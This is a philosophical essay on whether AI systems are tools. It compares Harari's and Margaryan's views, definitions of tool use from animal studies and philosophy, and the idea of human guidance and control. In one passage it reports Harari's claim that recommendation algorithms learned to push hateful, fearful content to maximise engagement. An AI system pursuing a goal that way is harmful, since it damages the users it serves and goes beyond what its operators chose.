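# Are AI systems tools? Human guidance, programmed instruction, self-organisation and problem-solving

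## What is being asked when people ask whether AI is a tool?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds machines to do work that people need intelligence to do, such as translating a letter, playing chess or repairing software. A tool, in the broadest sense, is anything someone uses to affect something else, as a carpenter uses a hammer on a nail. Most people readily count computers as tools, but they disagree about whether the AI systems of the 2020s are tools too. The disagreement has some practical importance because people draw conclusions from the label about who is responsible for what a system does and how closely anyone needs to watch it.

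The best-known case against the label comes from the Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari, who wrote *Sapiens*. Since at least 2024 he has told audiences that AI is an agent and not a tool. Keio University X Dignity Center's *Special Talk Event with Prof. Yuval Noah Harari* (2025) records him saying so in Tokyo, and he built a speech to political and business leaders around the claim at Davos in January 2026. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026), he said at Davos that a knife is a tool because the person holding it decides whether to cut salad or commit murder, while AI is a knife that can make that decision by itself. His short essay for the bookseller Barnes & Noble, *Artificial Intelligence*, draws the same contrast with Gutenberg's printing press, which could copy the Bible but could not write a new commentary on it.

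Harari uses a coffee machine to explain what he means by an agent in an October 2024 podcast interview, transcribed in The Singju Post's *Our AI Future Is Way Worse Than You Think* (2024). He says a machine that follows a fixed program is only an automatic machine, however good its coffee. He counts it as AI if, after observing a customer for weeks, it predicts from the customer's face and the time of day that they would like an espresso, and makes one before they press anything. That machine has learned something and acted on it unasked. He adds that it is "really" AI if it then offers a drink it has invented, which he calls Bestpresso.

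Harari reused the coffee machine example in the 2026 Tanner Lecture at Linacre College, Oxford, and stated the conditions for being an agent in general terms. According to Sina's *尤瓦尔·赫拉利最新演讲* (2026), an abridged Chinese text of the lecture, an agent has to make decisions and come up with new things by itself, and it should be able to learn what its makers do not know and change in ways they could not predict. It need not be conscious. An atom bomb is powerful but does none of this, and it cannot choose which city to destroy. Harari knew of no coffee machine on sale that would qualify either, but he thought chess programs did, since they have found strategies that no human player had thought of.

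The lecture also addressed the objection that a chess program may not be an agent outside its own small world, since it works only on a board that people designed and with electricity that people supply. Harari replied that every known intelligence depends on surroundings it did not make, a point also summarised in Video Highlight's *AI has hacked the code of human civilization*. A human on Mars would do about as well as a chess program in the jungle. This reply addresses dependence, but not the separate worry that people built the chess program for a purpose, whereas nobody built fish to live in the sea.

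*AI is not an agent* (Margaryan, 2025) rejects outright Harari's statement in an interview on the American television programme *The Daily Show*, calling it an "erroneous but increasingly dominant way of thinking about AI". Anoush Margaryan, a professor at Copenhagen Business School and a visiting fellow at the Oxford Internet Institute, a University of Oxford department that studies digital technology, published the piece on the institute's website in August 2025. Margaryan says public talk about AI describes it as a competitor that displaces people, a collaborator that works beside them, or a tool that a person directs. Margaryan places Harari's remark in the first category and defends the view of AI as a tool, arguing that machines lack the forethought and self-reflection that an agent needs.

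The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor regard AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, while Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, has likened it to a mysterious creature.

### Three questions in one sentence

Someone who says that AI is a tool may be answering any of three questions, so Harari and Margaryan are only partly giving opposite answers to the same one. The first question is about kind, or what sort of thing an AI system is, whether or not anybody is using it. The second is about role, or what part the system plays in what a person is doing when they use it. The third is how people ought to build and treat AI systems.

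A hired driver shows how much the answers can differ. To a passenger who is late for a train, the driver is a means of getting to the station, as a bicycle might have been. But the driver is a person rather than a tool, and can choose the route or refuse the fare. How others ought to treat the driver depends much more on what the driver is than on the role the driver plays in the journey. An employer, for example, owes the driver wages and rest, neither of which is owed to a bicycle.

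The same distinction applies to Harari's examples. The coffee machine that invents Bestpresso might be an agent by his standard, but its role is still to make coffee for somebody. His favourite real example is the recommendation algorithm, the software that picks which post or video a social media user sees next. As he tells it in The Singju Post's transcript, the companies gave these algorithms one goal, to keep people on the platform for longer, and the algorithms discovered that material provoking hatred, fear or greed did this best. No executive had chosen that method, yet the companies were using the algorithms to sell more advertising. Harari holds that the algorithms made decisions of their own, but he also said that he did not want to absolve the people involved of responsibility.

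Margaryan answers all three questions in a short article. The claim that machines currently lack the features of an agent is about kind. The description of a person using AI to act on some object, for that person's own purposes, is about role. The statement that AI "should remain firmly under human control" is about what people ought to do. So is the view of the philosophers Josiah Ober and John Tasioulas, whom Margaryan cites, that developers should make AI systems as intelligent tools and not as substitutes for human agency.

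These claims need separate support. People use drivers, and shepherds use dogs, so using something for a purpose does not settle what kind of thing it is. The claim about kind and the claim about control are also separate, and neither implies the other. Nobody urges that hammers remain under human control, because that advice has a point only where people could do otherwise, by building systems that run without supervision or by handing them decisions that someone used to make.

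Harari may not disagree with Margaryan about what people ought to do, since someone can think AI is an agent and, for that reason, want to control it tightly. His Davos speech, in Digital Watch's transcript, led up to the question of whether governments will recognise AI systems as legal persons, meaning entities that the law allows to own property or bring a lawsuit. He said that AIs are "obviously not persons" in the ordinary sense, because they have neither body nor mind. Corporations already have legal personhood in many countries, as do some rivers in New Zealand and some gods in India, but in all those cases humans make the decisions. An AI system, he argued, could make them itself. He left the choice to his listeners and asked those who would refuse how they meant to prevent it.

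The two do disagree about what kind of thing AI is, though less directly than their slogans suggest. Harari counts anything that can learn, decide and invent as an agent, whether or not it is conscious, while Margaryan requires an agent to act with intention and reflect on what it does. A chess program could meet Harari's standard and fail Margaryan's, so they might agree about everything the program does and still disagree about whether to call it an agent. Both also assume, without defending it, that a thing cannot be a tool and an agent at once.

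A further position makes sense mainly as an answer about role. Creative Differences' *AI is not just a tool*, an essay in an online newsletter, rejects both labels and calls AI an extension of the people who use it. It draws on the German philosopher Martin Heidegger, who observed that a carpenter at work attends to the nail and hardly notices the hammer until it breaks. The essay's writer had come to use a web browser's automatic summaries almost without thinking, and noticed the feature only when a summary came out garbled. This is a believable account of what it is like to use such software, but it doesn't establish much about what the software is, since the same could be true of a notebook, a pair of glasses or a good secretary.

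### What an AI system consists of

Judging any of these claims takes some knowledge of how people make AI systems. A computer program is a set of instructions that a computer carries out. In an ordinary program, such as one that runs a coffee machine, a person has written each step: heat the water to 93 degrees, run the pump for 25 seconds, stop. If the coffee comes out weak, a programmer can find the line responsible and change it.

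The central part of a present-day AI system is a model, a mathematical object that turns inputs into outputs and consists mostly of numbers called weights, often many billions of them. In a language model, the sort behind chatbots, the input is text and the output is a set of probabilities for the next small piece of text. An automatic process called training sets the weights. A program runs the model on an example, compares its output with the text that actually came next, and shifts each weight very slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. The program repeats this over an enormous quantity of text. Later rounds of training usually score whole answers or finished tasks. People write the training program, choose the examples and decide what earns a good score, but they do not specify line by line what the finished model will do with a given input.

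A prompt is the text a model receives when someone uses it. It contains the user's request and, in most products, standing instructions from the company that offers the product. Changing the prompt changes the model's output but not its weights.

In the simplest chatbot, software passes the prompt to the model, adds the piece of text the model produces to the end of the prompt, and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating this until the answer is complete. The person reads the answer and decides whether to act on it, and the software does nothing more until that person types again.

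*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an AI agent as a software system that includes one or more AI models and takes actions within some environment, such as clicking a button on a web page. The agents most relevant to the comparison with tools choose and take a series of actions towards a goal. In this technical sense, the word "agent" doesn't imply a mind or moral responsibility, so an engineer can call a product an agent without agreeing with Harari.

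A programmer might ask a coding agent to find out why a checkout page fails for customers abroad and fix it, without specifying any of the steps. The model produces commands, for instance to list the files, open one of them or run the tests. The surrounding software runs each command and adds the result to the model's next input, which the model uses to produce another command. If a repair breaks something else, the error message goes into the next input. This loop can run for hours without anyone typing anything more.

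The same model can run both the chatbot and the coding agent. Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which designers intend an agent to operate without its user's involvement, and they treat it as a design choice separate from the model's capability. They imagine the same model being asked to help a user understand how generative AI has affected the American economy. In a "copilot" version, the user plans the work and opens the search engine, and the system suggests search terms or summarises a report when asked. In a more autonomous version, the system draws up the plan and does the reading, and consults the user about preferences and direction. The user can pause it and request changes but may be unable to take over the work directly. Sensible people may therefore disagree about whether the same model is a tool if the question doesn't specify how it is being used.

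Engineers cause some confusion by also using the word "tool" for software that an agent can call on to act, such as a web browser or a calculator. The user need not be human either. Feng and colleagues write that an agent "can simultaneously be a user and be used". In their example, a person puts a medical question to a chatbot, and the chatbot sends a request to a second agent with specialised medical knowledge. The person is then the chatbot's user, and the chatbot is the medical agent's user.

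An AI system may satisfy one proposed definition of a tool and fail another, so the definitions come first. Four tests follow: whether a person guides the system, whether people programmed its behaviour, whether it organises itself, and whether it solves problems or only carries out a method someone has supplied.

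## How have people defined a tool?

Most people can pick out a tool without being able to define one. The computer scientist Robert St. Amant has often asked people to name three tools without thinking hard. He reports in Oxford University Press' *On animals and tools* that the most common answers are a hammer, a screwdriver and a saw, in that order. St. Amant admits this was a parlour game and not a study, but the answers suggest that when people argue over whether AI is "just a tool", they may have in mind objects that fit in the hand and do nothing until somebody picks them up.

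Biologists have argued for decades over how to define a tool, because they had to decide which of the many things animals do with objects count as tool use. According to St. Amant, a crow that fishes for insects with a leaf stem is using a tool, but a bird that builds a nest from twigs is not. An otter that pounds shellfish on a stone balanced on its chest is using a tool, but a chimpanzee that pounds a nut on rocky ground is not, though the two actions look very similar.

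Most of these verdicts rest on a relation with three parts, which the philosophers Dani and Ramsey (2025) describe in *Tool Use Beyond Humans* as a user acting with a tool on a target. The crow is the user, the stem is the tool and the insect is the target. A climber who grips a knob of rock does not fit this pattern, however skilful the grip, because the climber does not use the rock on anything else. User and target can be the same individual, as when a monkey scratches its own back with a stick. A person who has a program translate a letter also fits easily, with the program as the tool and the letter as the target. Most of the definitions below add further conditions.

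### Definitions from the study of animals

The biologists define tool use, which is an activity, so their definitions cover the user as much as the object. Any ranking of these definitions by strictness is rough, because a definition can be strict about the object but lenient about the target.

K. R. L. Hall's 1963 definition is one of the loosest. It says that an animal uses a tool when it uses an object, or another living creature, as a means to some advantage. The tool must not be part of the animal's own body, and using it must extend the range of the animal's movements or make them more efficient. A few years later, Jane van Lawick-Goodall, better known as Jane Goodall, narrowed this by requiring that the object work as an extension of the mouth, beak, hand or claw, and that the animal be pursuing an immediate goal. Dani and Ramsey point out that "immediate" has to be read loosely, since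 chimpanzees sometimes gather what they need for termite fishing and then walk half a mile before using it. They also read her definition as ruling out living tools, which Hall allowed.

St. Amant and a doctoral student, Thomas Horton, proposed a different kind of definition after building a robot that could carry out a simple task with a tool. Their 2008 paper, *Revisiting the Definition of Animal Tool Use*, defines tool use as "the exertion of control over a freely manipulable external object" for either of two goals. One is to change a target physically through moving contact, such as striking, prying or scratching. The other is to affect the flow of information between the user and its surroundings or other animals.

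They treat control as a matter of degree. A monkey that accidentally discourages a pursuer by knocking branches loose as it flees does not control the branches, so it is not using a tool. If a stone slips from a chimpanzee's grasp but still hits the nut, it would be hard to deny that the chimpanzee was using a hammer. A heron that scatters biscuit on the water to attract fish falls somewhere in between. They also require moving contact, in order to exclude cases where an animal only puts one thing on top of another. Without this requirement, a chimpanzee that put on a researcher's hat would be using a tool, because wearing the hat would change its own condition.

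The clause about information exists partly because biologists saw a gorilla test the depth of a pool with a stick as it waded through. The stick changed nothing important in the pool, but nearly everybody wanted to count it as a tool. St. Amant and Horton add the examples of an orangutan hiding behind a detached branch and a gorilla waving a sapling at an intruder. The clause matters a good deal for software, because a chatbot or a map works mainly by changing what somebody knows. Earlier definitions refer to altering the form, position or condition of something, and can cover such cases only if learning a fact counts as a change in a person's condition. Robert Shumaker, Kristina Walkup and Benjamin Beck, who published the current standard definition in 2011, accepted that reading. Dani and Ramsey quote them as saying that they considered adding a sentence about knowledge but decided the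 definition did not need it.

In 2011, Shumaker and colleagues revised a definition from Beck's 1980 book on animal tool behaviour. Beck required the object to be unattached to its surroundings. The user had to hold or carry it during use or just before, and had to be responsible for orienting it properly. Requiring an unattached object excluded the laboratory rat that presses a lever to get food. St. Amant and Horton thought this requirement excluded too much, and imagined a bird that catches the handle of a bucket with a hook. By Beck's definition, the bird uses a tool if the hook is loose, but not if the hook hangs from a string tied to the rim of a tube, even though the bird swings it just as skilfully. The 2011 definition accepts an attached object that the user can manipulate. It still excludes the rat, because the user must hold the tool and manipulate it directly. It also allows living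 tools, such as an infant that a macaque grabs and holds up as a shield against an attacker.

John Alcock's 1972 definition is more restrictive. The tool must be inanimate, so a dolphin's use of a sponge to protect its nose doesn't qualify if the sponge is alive. The animal must not have produced the tool inside its own body. The tool must also help the animal change the form or position of a separate object, which excludes scratching one's own back with a stick.

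The strictest proposal replaces tool use with a narrower activity that Dorothy Fragaszy and Madhur Mangalam named "tooling" in 2018. The animal must deliberately grasp an object, so that body and object move as one system, and then manage the contact between the object and a target. This excludes throwing a stone, because the stone leaves the hand before it reaches the target. In *Extending the Reach of Tooling Theory*, Colbourne, Auersperg and colleagues (2021) identified 201 forms of tool use in Shumaker and colleagues' catalogue and classified only 81 of them as tooling.

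Specialists have not agreed on a definition of a tool that anyone could simply apply to AI. In *A Tool for Every Job*, Crain, Giray and Abramson (2013) broke ten widely cited definitions of tool use into 19 separate requirements and found none that all ten shared. The most common requirement, that the object be external to the user, appeared in seven definitions. Four requirements appeared in only one definition each. They also reviewed 100 publications from 1887 to 2009 that described tool use, and fewer than half clearly stated which definition they used.

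This count probably overstates the disagreement, since it depends on how finely one divides the wording. Alcock's definition, for example, is not among the seven, but it refers to an inanimate object that an animal handles, which can hardly be part of the animal's living body. Dani and Ramsey find the same relation of user, tool and target in the definitions of Hall, van Lawick-Goodall, Alcock, and Shumaker and colleagues, and this relation is the best candidate for a common core.

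Some researchers also doubt that the broad definitions are much use. Biologists had hoped that tool use would be a sign of intelligence. Dani and Ramsey describe a 2011 experiment by Irmgard Teschke and colleagues on the woodpecker finch, a species in which some populations use tools and others do not. The tool users were no better than the others at problems involving physical objects, and did better at only one general learning task. Biologists can infer little about an animal from its membership in a category that includes both a wasp pounding earth with a pebble and a chimpanzee cracking nuts. Similarly, a chatbot may well be a tool by a definition as loose as Hall's, but we can infer very little from that about how it works or how closely anyone should watch it.

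### Tools and machines

Historians and economists defined tools by contrast with machines, to describe what changed when factories replaced workshops.

Lewis Mumford, the American historian of technology, distinguished tools from machines in *Technics and Civilization* (1934). According to Hubert, Mumford held that the essential difference is how far a device operates independently of the operator's skill and motive power. A person manipulates a tool, whereas a machine tends towards automatic action. Mumford placed machine tools such as the lathe between the two, since they have a machine's accuracy but still need a skilled worker's attention.

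Skill and motive power don't always go together, though, and writers who separate them distinguish tools from machines in different ways. In *Tools and Machines*, Mitcham and Mackey say that a tool needs both energy and guidance from its user, while a modern machine needs only guidance. A cyclist provides both by pedalling and steering, but a driver only steers, so on this account a car is a machine even though somebody guides it the whole time it moves.

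Marx, in *Capital Volume One*, had already rejected the idea that a tool is powered by a person and a machine by something else. By that test, an ox-drawn plough, which is thousands of years old, would be a machine. Claussen's circular loom, which a single worker could operate and which wove 96,000 picks, or passes of thread, a minute, would be a mere tool until it was connected to a steam engine. Marx looked instead at what does the skilled part of the work. At a spinning wheel, the foot supplies the power while the hand spins the thread with the spindle. A machine replaces a tool when a mechanism takes over the hand's part, whatever supplies the power. John Wyatt's spinning machine of 1735 was powered by an ass, but Marx counted it as a machine because it did the work of the fingers. Wyatt himself described it as a machine "to spin without fingers". The worker's new job was to watch the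 machine and correct its mistakes, much like a person supervising an AI agent.

Charles Babbage, the English mathematician who designed early mechanical computers, had defined a machine more simply, and Marx quoted his definition with partial approval in *Marx's Economic Manuscripts of 1861-63*. In Babbage's account, the division of labour reduces each process to the use of a simple tool, and a machine is the union of these tools, driven by one source of power. Both men therefore saw machines as containing tools. A stocking loom knits with thousands of needles, and Marx writes of the machine performing operations "with its tools". Engineers likewise speak of an AI agent as having tools.

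Marx's account is closest to the ordinary idea of a machine as a device that carries out an operation by its own mechanism once somebody starts it. Such a device can still be a tool in the broadest sense, since a mill owner uses a loom to affect thread. Only someone who defines the two words as mutually exclusive, as Mumford does, has to conclude that a machine is not a tool.

### Philosophers on tools

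Aristotle counted people among tools. In the *Politics*, he says that a helmsman has a lifeless tool in the rudder and a living one in the lookout. *Is AI a tool or are you?*, an undated essay by a philosopher writing as Hilarius Bookbinder, quotes the passage. The examples happen to match the two goals in St. Amant and Horton's definition, since the rudder turns the ship and the lookout tells the helmsman what lies ahead.

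Aristotle then calls a slave a living tool, and a few lines later imagines tools that could do their own work, either on command or by anticipating what was wanted. If shuttles could weave by themselves and picks could play the lyre, master craftsmen would need no assistants and masters would need no slaves. Aristotle still treats the imaginary shuttle as a tool. It seems that a tool can work alone and anticipate orders, presumably because the weaving would still serve somebody else's purpose.

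In the same pages, Aristotle went on to argue that some people are slaves by nature, mistaking a role that others forced on them for a fact about what they were. Hilarius Bookbinder accepts that one person can use another as a tool but denies that anyone can properly do so. We can object to how the master treats the slave without denying that the master was using the slave.

Heidegger called a hammer "ready-to-hand" when the carpenter using it hardly notices it, and "present-at-hand" when the carpenter stops to examine it as an object. Hilarius Bookbinder recognises both conditions, from wearing eyeglasses for years without thinking about them and from making a self-conscious first cut with a new bandsaw. Bookbinder complains that Heidegger never defines a tool. That is fair, though *Being and Time* (1927) does say that equipment is always for something, and that no item of equipment is what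 it is in isolation. A hammer, for example, belongs with nails, boards and a building that somebody wants to put up. *An Agent or a Tool?* (2025), which has Heidegger in its subtitle, argues that philosophers would do better to think of current AI programs as tools than as agents.

Jon Dron, a professor at Athabasca University in Canada who studies learning and technology, defines a tool in *Just a metatool?* as an object with a purpose that can extend what an intelligent agent is able to do. The agent performs some organised action with it, and the action changes something other than the tool itself. In Dron's words, a tool is what somebody "does something with in order to do something to something else". The object can be a physical thing, a piece of software or an idea.

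An object is a tool because of the way somebody uses it. A pebble is a tool when someone sharpens a knife on it, but not when it is part of a block of concrete. Paper isn't a tool when someone writes on it, but becomes one when someone uses it to scoop up dirt. Stephen Downes, who also writes about education, objects that pen and paper together might be a tool, and asks whether an elephant would count as an intelligent agent. These are reasonable complaints about borderline cases, but Downes thinks the definition works.

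Dron adds that the user has to organise the work, a condition that matters more for AI. A dish sponge is a tool, but a dishwasher is an appliance, because the machine controls the washing once somebody has loaded it. A vacuum cleaner is mixed, since its motor sucks up dirt by itself while a person steers the hose. A shepherd's commands and treats are tools, but the sheepdog that responds to them is not. Dron groups generative AI, which produces text or images, with the dishwasher and the dog. The user's prompt is a tool, while the AI system does the work by itself and uses tools of its own. He calls such a system a "metatool".

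Dron's reasoning depends on the claim that a tool for running another tool is not necessarily a tool for the second tool's task. A computer is a tool for running programs, and a program may be a tool for repairing a disk, but he denies that this makes the computer a tool for repairing the disk. Most people, however, would say that they had used their computer to repair a disk. A definition that excludes this usage recommends a new use of the word as much as it describes the old one. Dron recommends the new use because he thinks that calling a generative AI system a "tool" leads people to overrate their own part in what it produces.

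Hilarius Bookbinder starts from a similar worry and proposes that a tool must increase its user's agency, meaning roughly what a person can do as their own action. A rake lets someone clear leaves faster and with less strain on the back, and the person is still the one clearing them. The elaborate contraptions that Rube Goldberg drew are only pseudo-tools, because they take far more trouble than doing the job by hand. Bookbinder offers this as a necessary condition, not a full definition, and leaves open whether a pacemaker or the sun would be a tool.

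By this condition, the same thing can stop being a tool as a person comes to depend on it. Morphine after an operation frees the patient from pain and lets them do more, but it takes that freedom away if they become addicted. Hilarius Bookbinder makes a similar point about students who hand in work written by ChatGPT and cannot remember what they supposedly wrote. However, the condition conflates being a tool with being good for the user. A blunt saw that makes a job slower still seems to be a tool, though a bad one.

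### Role, kind and six test cases

These definitions also differ in whether they treat being a tool as a role an object plays or as the kind of object it is. If it is a role, a pebble can stop being a tool without itself changing. Definitions by kind count a hammer as a tool even while it sits in a drawer.

Hall, van Lawick-Goodall and Aristotle define tools mainly by role. So do St. Amant and Horton, though they require an object that the user can move freely. Tooling is also a role, though a very demanding one. Heidegger's remarks about equipment and Hilarius Bookbinder's condition also concern role. Mumford, Babbage, Marx, and Mitcham and Mackey are concerned with kinds of device. Alcock, Beck, and Shumaker and colleagues start from a role and then restrict what can fill it, for example to inanimate or unattached objects. Dron's definition also starts from a role, but applying it to a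 dishwasher requires looking at how the machine works to find out who organises the washing.

We will test the definitions on six cases, the first of which is a hammer. The second is a washing machine, which runs a fixed programme after somebody loads it, chooses a setting and presses start. The third is a guide dog. Its blind handler decides where to go and gives directions, while the dog steers around obstacles and refuses any command that would take them both into traffic. The other three cases are software. A route planner finds a way between two addresses using a search method that programmers wrote, and the traveller can follow or ignore its directions. The last two are a chatbot, which waits after each answer, and a coding agent, which keeps working towards a goal by itself.

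The table applies some of the definitions to the hammer, the washing machine and the guide dog. Most entries follow from the wording of the definitions, since few of the writers considered such cases. Dron comes closest, by considering the dishwasher and the sheepdog.

| Definition | Role or kind | Hammer | Washing machine | Guide dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hall | Role | Tool | Tool | Tool |
| Aristotle | Role | Tool | Tool | Tool |
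| St. Amant and Horton | Mainly role | Tool | Probably not | Unclear |
| Alcock | Both | Tool | Unclear | Not a tool |
| Shumaker and colleagues | Both | Tool | Not a tool | Unclear |
| Dron | Both | Tool | Not a tool | Not a tool |
| Mumford | Kind | Tool | Machine | Neither |

A hammer and Harari's knife both count as tools under every one of these definitions, so neither helps anyone choose between them. Arguments that begin with such examples tend to make the question look easier than it is, because the object is a kind of tool and the person holding it is also using it as a tool.

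Definitions that exclude the washing machine do so for different reasons. Mumford and Dron exclude it because it does the washing by itself. Shumaker and colleagues would exclude it because nobody holds it, whether or not it is automated. A person who presses the start button is much like the rat that presses a lever for food. A loose role definition includes the machine because its owner uses it to clean clothes.

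The easiest way to judge whether a guide dog is a tool is to compare it with a white cane. The cane does for a blind person what the stick did for the gorilla, so it is plainly a tool by St. Amant and Horton's clause on information. The dog does much of the same work, and its owner holds it by a harness. But it is a doubtful case because the owner directs the dog without moving it as one moves a cane, and sometimes relies on it to disobey. The dog is still a tool by Hall's definition or Aristotle's. Calling it a tool describes what it does for its owner, who still has to feed it, let it rest and eventually allow it to retire.

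## Does a tool need a person to guide it while it works?

Mumford and Dron both say that a device that does its work by itself is not a tool. The same idea appears in everyday arguments about AI, usually in terms of guidance. Crul (2023), in *The enduring tool metaphor in AI discourse*, describes tools as things that "remain reliant on our guidance" and stay where people leave them, whereas a machine "does not need the guidance of our hand". Crul labels each description "co-authored by a human", presumably because an AI system wrote the rest.

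As an argument about AI, the idea runs like this:

1. A tool works only under human guidance.
2. Some AI systems work without human guidance.
3. Those AI systems are therefore not tools.

The conclusion follows only if "guidance" means the same thing in both premises, and it can mean at least four things. A carpenter handles a hammer, moving it through every stroke. A programmer may instruct a computer in each step it takes. Someone who asks a coding agent to repair a checkout page sets a goal and lets the agent choose the actions. A person may also supervise a device, watching it with the power to stop or correct it.

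Kinds of guidance also differ in when they happen. Handling lasts as long as the hand is moving the object, but a person can finish giving instructions or setting a goal before the device starts. Supervision lasts throughout the work, though a supervisor who sees nothing wrong may never intervene.

People who write about AI tend to use one of these meanings without mentioning the others. An article on the technology website Built In argues that AI is like any other tool because it "requires human input to provide the desired results". This uses much the same premise as the argument above to reach the opposite conclusion. Both could be right about the facts, since a coding agent needs somebody to tell it what to do but doesn't need anybody to guide it while it works. Nick Potkalitsky, who writes about AI in schools, holds that AI tools "should always operate under human guidance", by which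 he means supervision. But that is advice about how to use AI, and whether people follow it doesn't change what kind of thing the system is.

### When control ends before the effect

An Egyptian vulture cracks an egg by dropping a stone on it. Once the vulture lets go, nothing guides the stone as it falls and hits the egg. Van Lawick-Goodall nevertheless treated birds that drop or throw stones as model cases of tool use. Dani and Ramsey call this kind of use "releasing" and distinguish it from "retention", where the user holds the object throughout. They object to the narrower concept of tooling partly because it leaves out throwing, dropping and baiting, which include some of the behaviour that first made biologists curious about animal tools.

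St. Amant and Horton count a dropped stone as a tool if the user controls its trajectory, which the vulture does by choosing where to release it. They imagine three vultures. One cracks the egg, one hits it without cracking it before an intruder frightens the bird away, and one misses. All three are using a tool because each is plainly trying to hit the egg, but an animal that tosses a stone randomly into the air is not. On this view, the user only needs to control the stone before releasing it, and doesn't have to hit the target.

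Shumaker and colleagues also allow the user to let go of the tool, since their definition requires the user to hold and manipulate it "during or prior to use". But as Dani and Ramsey point out, this definition counts hunting with a spear or a bow as tool use and hunting with a rifle as "construction", the category that includes building a nest. The rifle is treated differently because the shooter does not directly manipulate the bullet and is not entirely responsible for the connections between rifle, bullet and animal. Dani and Ramsey think that shooting is much closer to throwing a spear, and they are surely right. An archer and a shooter both take aim and release a projectile that they can no longer control. The rifle puts more mechanism between the hand and the projectile, but a definition that excludes it for that reason will be hard to apply to most modern devices.

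A trap takes the user further away from the effect. The trapper sets it and goes home, and a rabbit sets it off hours later. Unlike the vulture, which decided when and where the stone would fall, the trapper doesn't know when the trap will close or on which animal. St. Amant and Horton say that we don't generally regard a hunter who leaves a salt lick in the woods for deer as using a tool. A trap seems a better candidate for a tool, because it does something definite once an animal touches it.

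The delay shouldn't matter by itself. St. Amant and Horton make a similar point about a chimpanzee that stacks boxes and climbs them to reach fruit. They doubt that this is tool use, but they think a long pause between stacking and climbing shouldn't affect whether it counts.

Once somebody sets a thermostat to 20 degrees, it turns the heating on when the room gets colder and off when the room is warm enough, whether or not anyone is at home. The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt's 1978 account of guidance helps to describe this. Di Nucci explains in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance* that Frankfurt called behaviour purposive when something stands ready to adjust its course and make up for interference. When a person acts, the person does the adjusting, but in other cases an independent mechanism does it, as when the pupils of the eyes widen in the dark. Frankfurt was trying to separate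 actions from mere bodily movements, but a thermostat is also a good example of such a mechanism, because it guides the heating after a person has set the temperature.

A washing machine runs through a sequence of filling, heating, turning and draining. Its engineers specified all the steps, but the person who presses start may not know them.

The table compares these cases with a coding agent and a gardener hired to tidy a hedge.

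| Case | Handling | Instructions for each step | Goal | Supervision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulture's stone | Until release | None | From the user | None after release |
| Rifle bullet | Of the rifle only | None | From the user | None after firing |
| Set trap | Until the user leaves | From the maker, beforehand | From the user | None once the user leaves |
| Thermostat | Only to set it | From the maker, beforehand | From the user | Possible |
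| Washing machine | Only to load and start it | From the maker, beforehand | From the user | Possible |
| Coding agent | None | Usually none | From the user | Possible |
| Hired gardener | None | Usually none | From the employer | Possible |

### The dilemma

The coding agent and the gardener receive the same guidance, and this is what makes the argument hard to repair.

If guidance means handling, the argument succeeds, and a coding agent is not a tool because it works without being handled. But by the same standard, washing machines and thermostats are not tools either, and nor is a trap once the trapper has gone home. If the handling has to last until the effect, the stone a vulture throws stops being a tool once the vulture lets go. Aristotle's *Politics* already links guidance to the hand, describing a self-weaving shuttle that works "without a hand to guide" it.

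Accepting these exclusions, as Mumford and Dron do for automatic machines, is consistent, but it doesn't support any special conclusion about AI. By the same reasoning, a dishwasher isn't a tool, yet nobody infers that it is an agent or that its owner has no responsibility if it floods the kitchen.

If guidance means setting a goal, the washing machine and the trap count as tools again, because somebody wanted clean clothes or a rabbit. But so does the coding agent, because somebody asked it to repair the checkout page. It no longer works "without human guidance", so the argument fails for the systems that prompted it. The gardener also counts as a tool, because an employer set the goal and the gardener worked out the rest alone.

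Aristotle counted some people as tools, so he would have accepted this last result. Most people today would be reluctant to, at least if "tool" describes what the gardener is. Dron gives the example of asking a friend to pick up some shopping. He says the techniques of persuasion might be tools, but the friend is not, because the friend organises the shopping.

The other two meanings of guidance have the same problem. If a tool must receive instructions for each step, a hammer is not a tool, but a call-centre worker who reads from a script comes much closer to being one. Dron compares such workers to appliances, because they have been "programmed" and then run by themselves, and he counts the script as the tool. If a tool must have a supervisor, the stone and the trap are not tools, but the gardener is one whenever the employer is watching.

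Combining the four meanings doesn't help either, because a definition that required all of them would exclude the hammer, and one that required only one would include the gardener.

The simplest fix is to add that a tool cannot be a person. This correctly excludes the gardener, and many people probably assume it already. But it excludes the gardener for being a person, which has nothing to do with guidance. Excluding AI systems in the same way would require showing that they resemble people in some relevant respect. Working unattended would not show this, because thermostats do it too.

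### Designers, stop buttons and foresight

A defender of the guidance definition might say that a washing machine is guided by people, because its engineers guided it in advance. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) develop a philosophical theory of this kind of control in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, though the theory is about responsibility, not the meaning of "tool". They developed it with weapons in mind, especially those that, once launched, select and attack targets without further human intervention. They argue that people can keep control of such a system if its design meets two conditions.

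One condition, which they call "tracking", is that the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, gives the example of a passenger in a self-driving car who wants to get home in time for a football match. The passenger also wants to arrive alive, so the car should not corner at high speed. It should also obey traffic law, even if the passenger habitually ignores a certain stop sign. The other condition, "tracing", requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and appreciates their own moral responsibility for what it does.

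If guidance from a designer counts, the washing machine is a tool again and the gardener still isn't, since nobody designed the gardener. But the original claim was about guidance while the tool works. Counting designers' guidance also makes the argument much less useful for showing that AI systems aren't tools, because every AI system has designers who tried to influence its behaviour. A critic would have to show that their influence was too weak or too general to count as guidance. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's conditions would be too demanding a test. Even a thermostat would fail it, since it responds to temperature and not to anybody's moral reasons.

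The defender could instead rely on the power to stop the device. In a passage that Di Nucci quotes, Frankfurt illustrated guidance with a driver whose car is coasting downhill. The driver is content with the speed and direction and may never touch the controls, but still guides the car because they are prepared to intervene and able to do so more or less effectively. *The Guidance Theory of Action* (2021) criticises later theories of human action built on this idea, but the example still describes supervision well.

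It isn't obvious how direct the power to stop a system has to be. In *Who's Afraid of Robots?*, Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio (2014) discuss a department whose office lights come on automatically when somebody enters the corridor. They argue that the department has handed over the activity of controlling the lights without losing control of them. Control is a capacity, and people can have it while doing nothing. A security guard who watches a bank's front door all night while thieves break in from underneath is performing the activity of controlling but has no real control. The department may have control of the lights even without an off switch, as long as its members can vote to get rid of the system.

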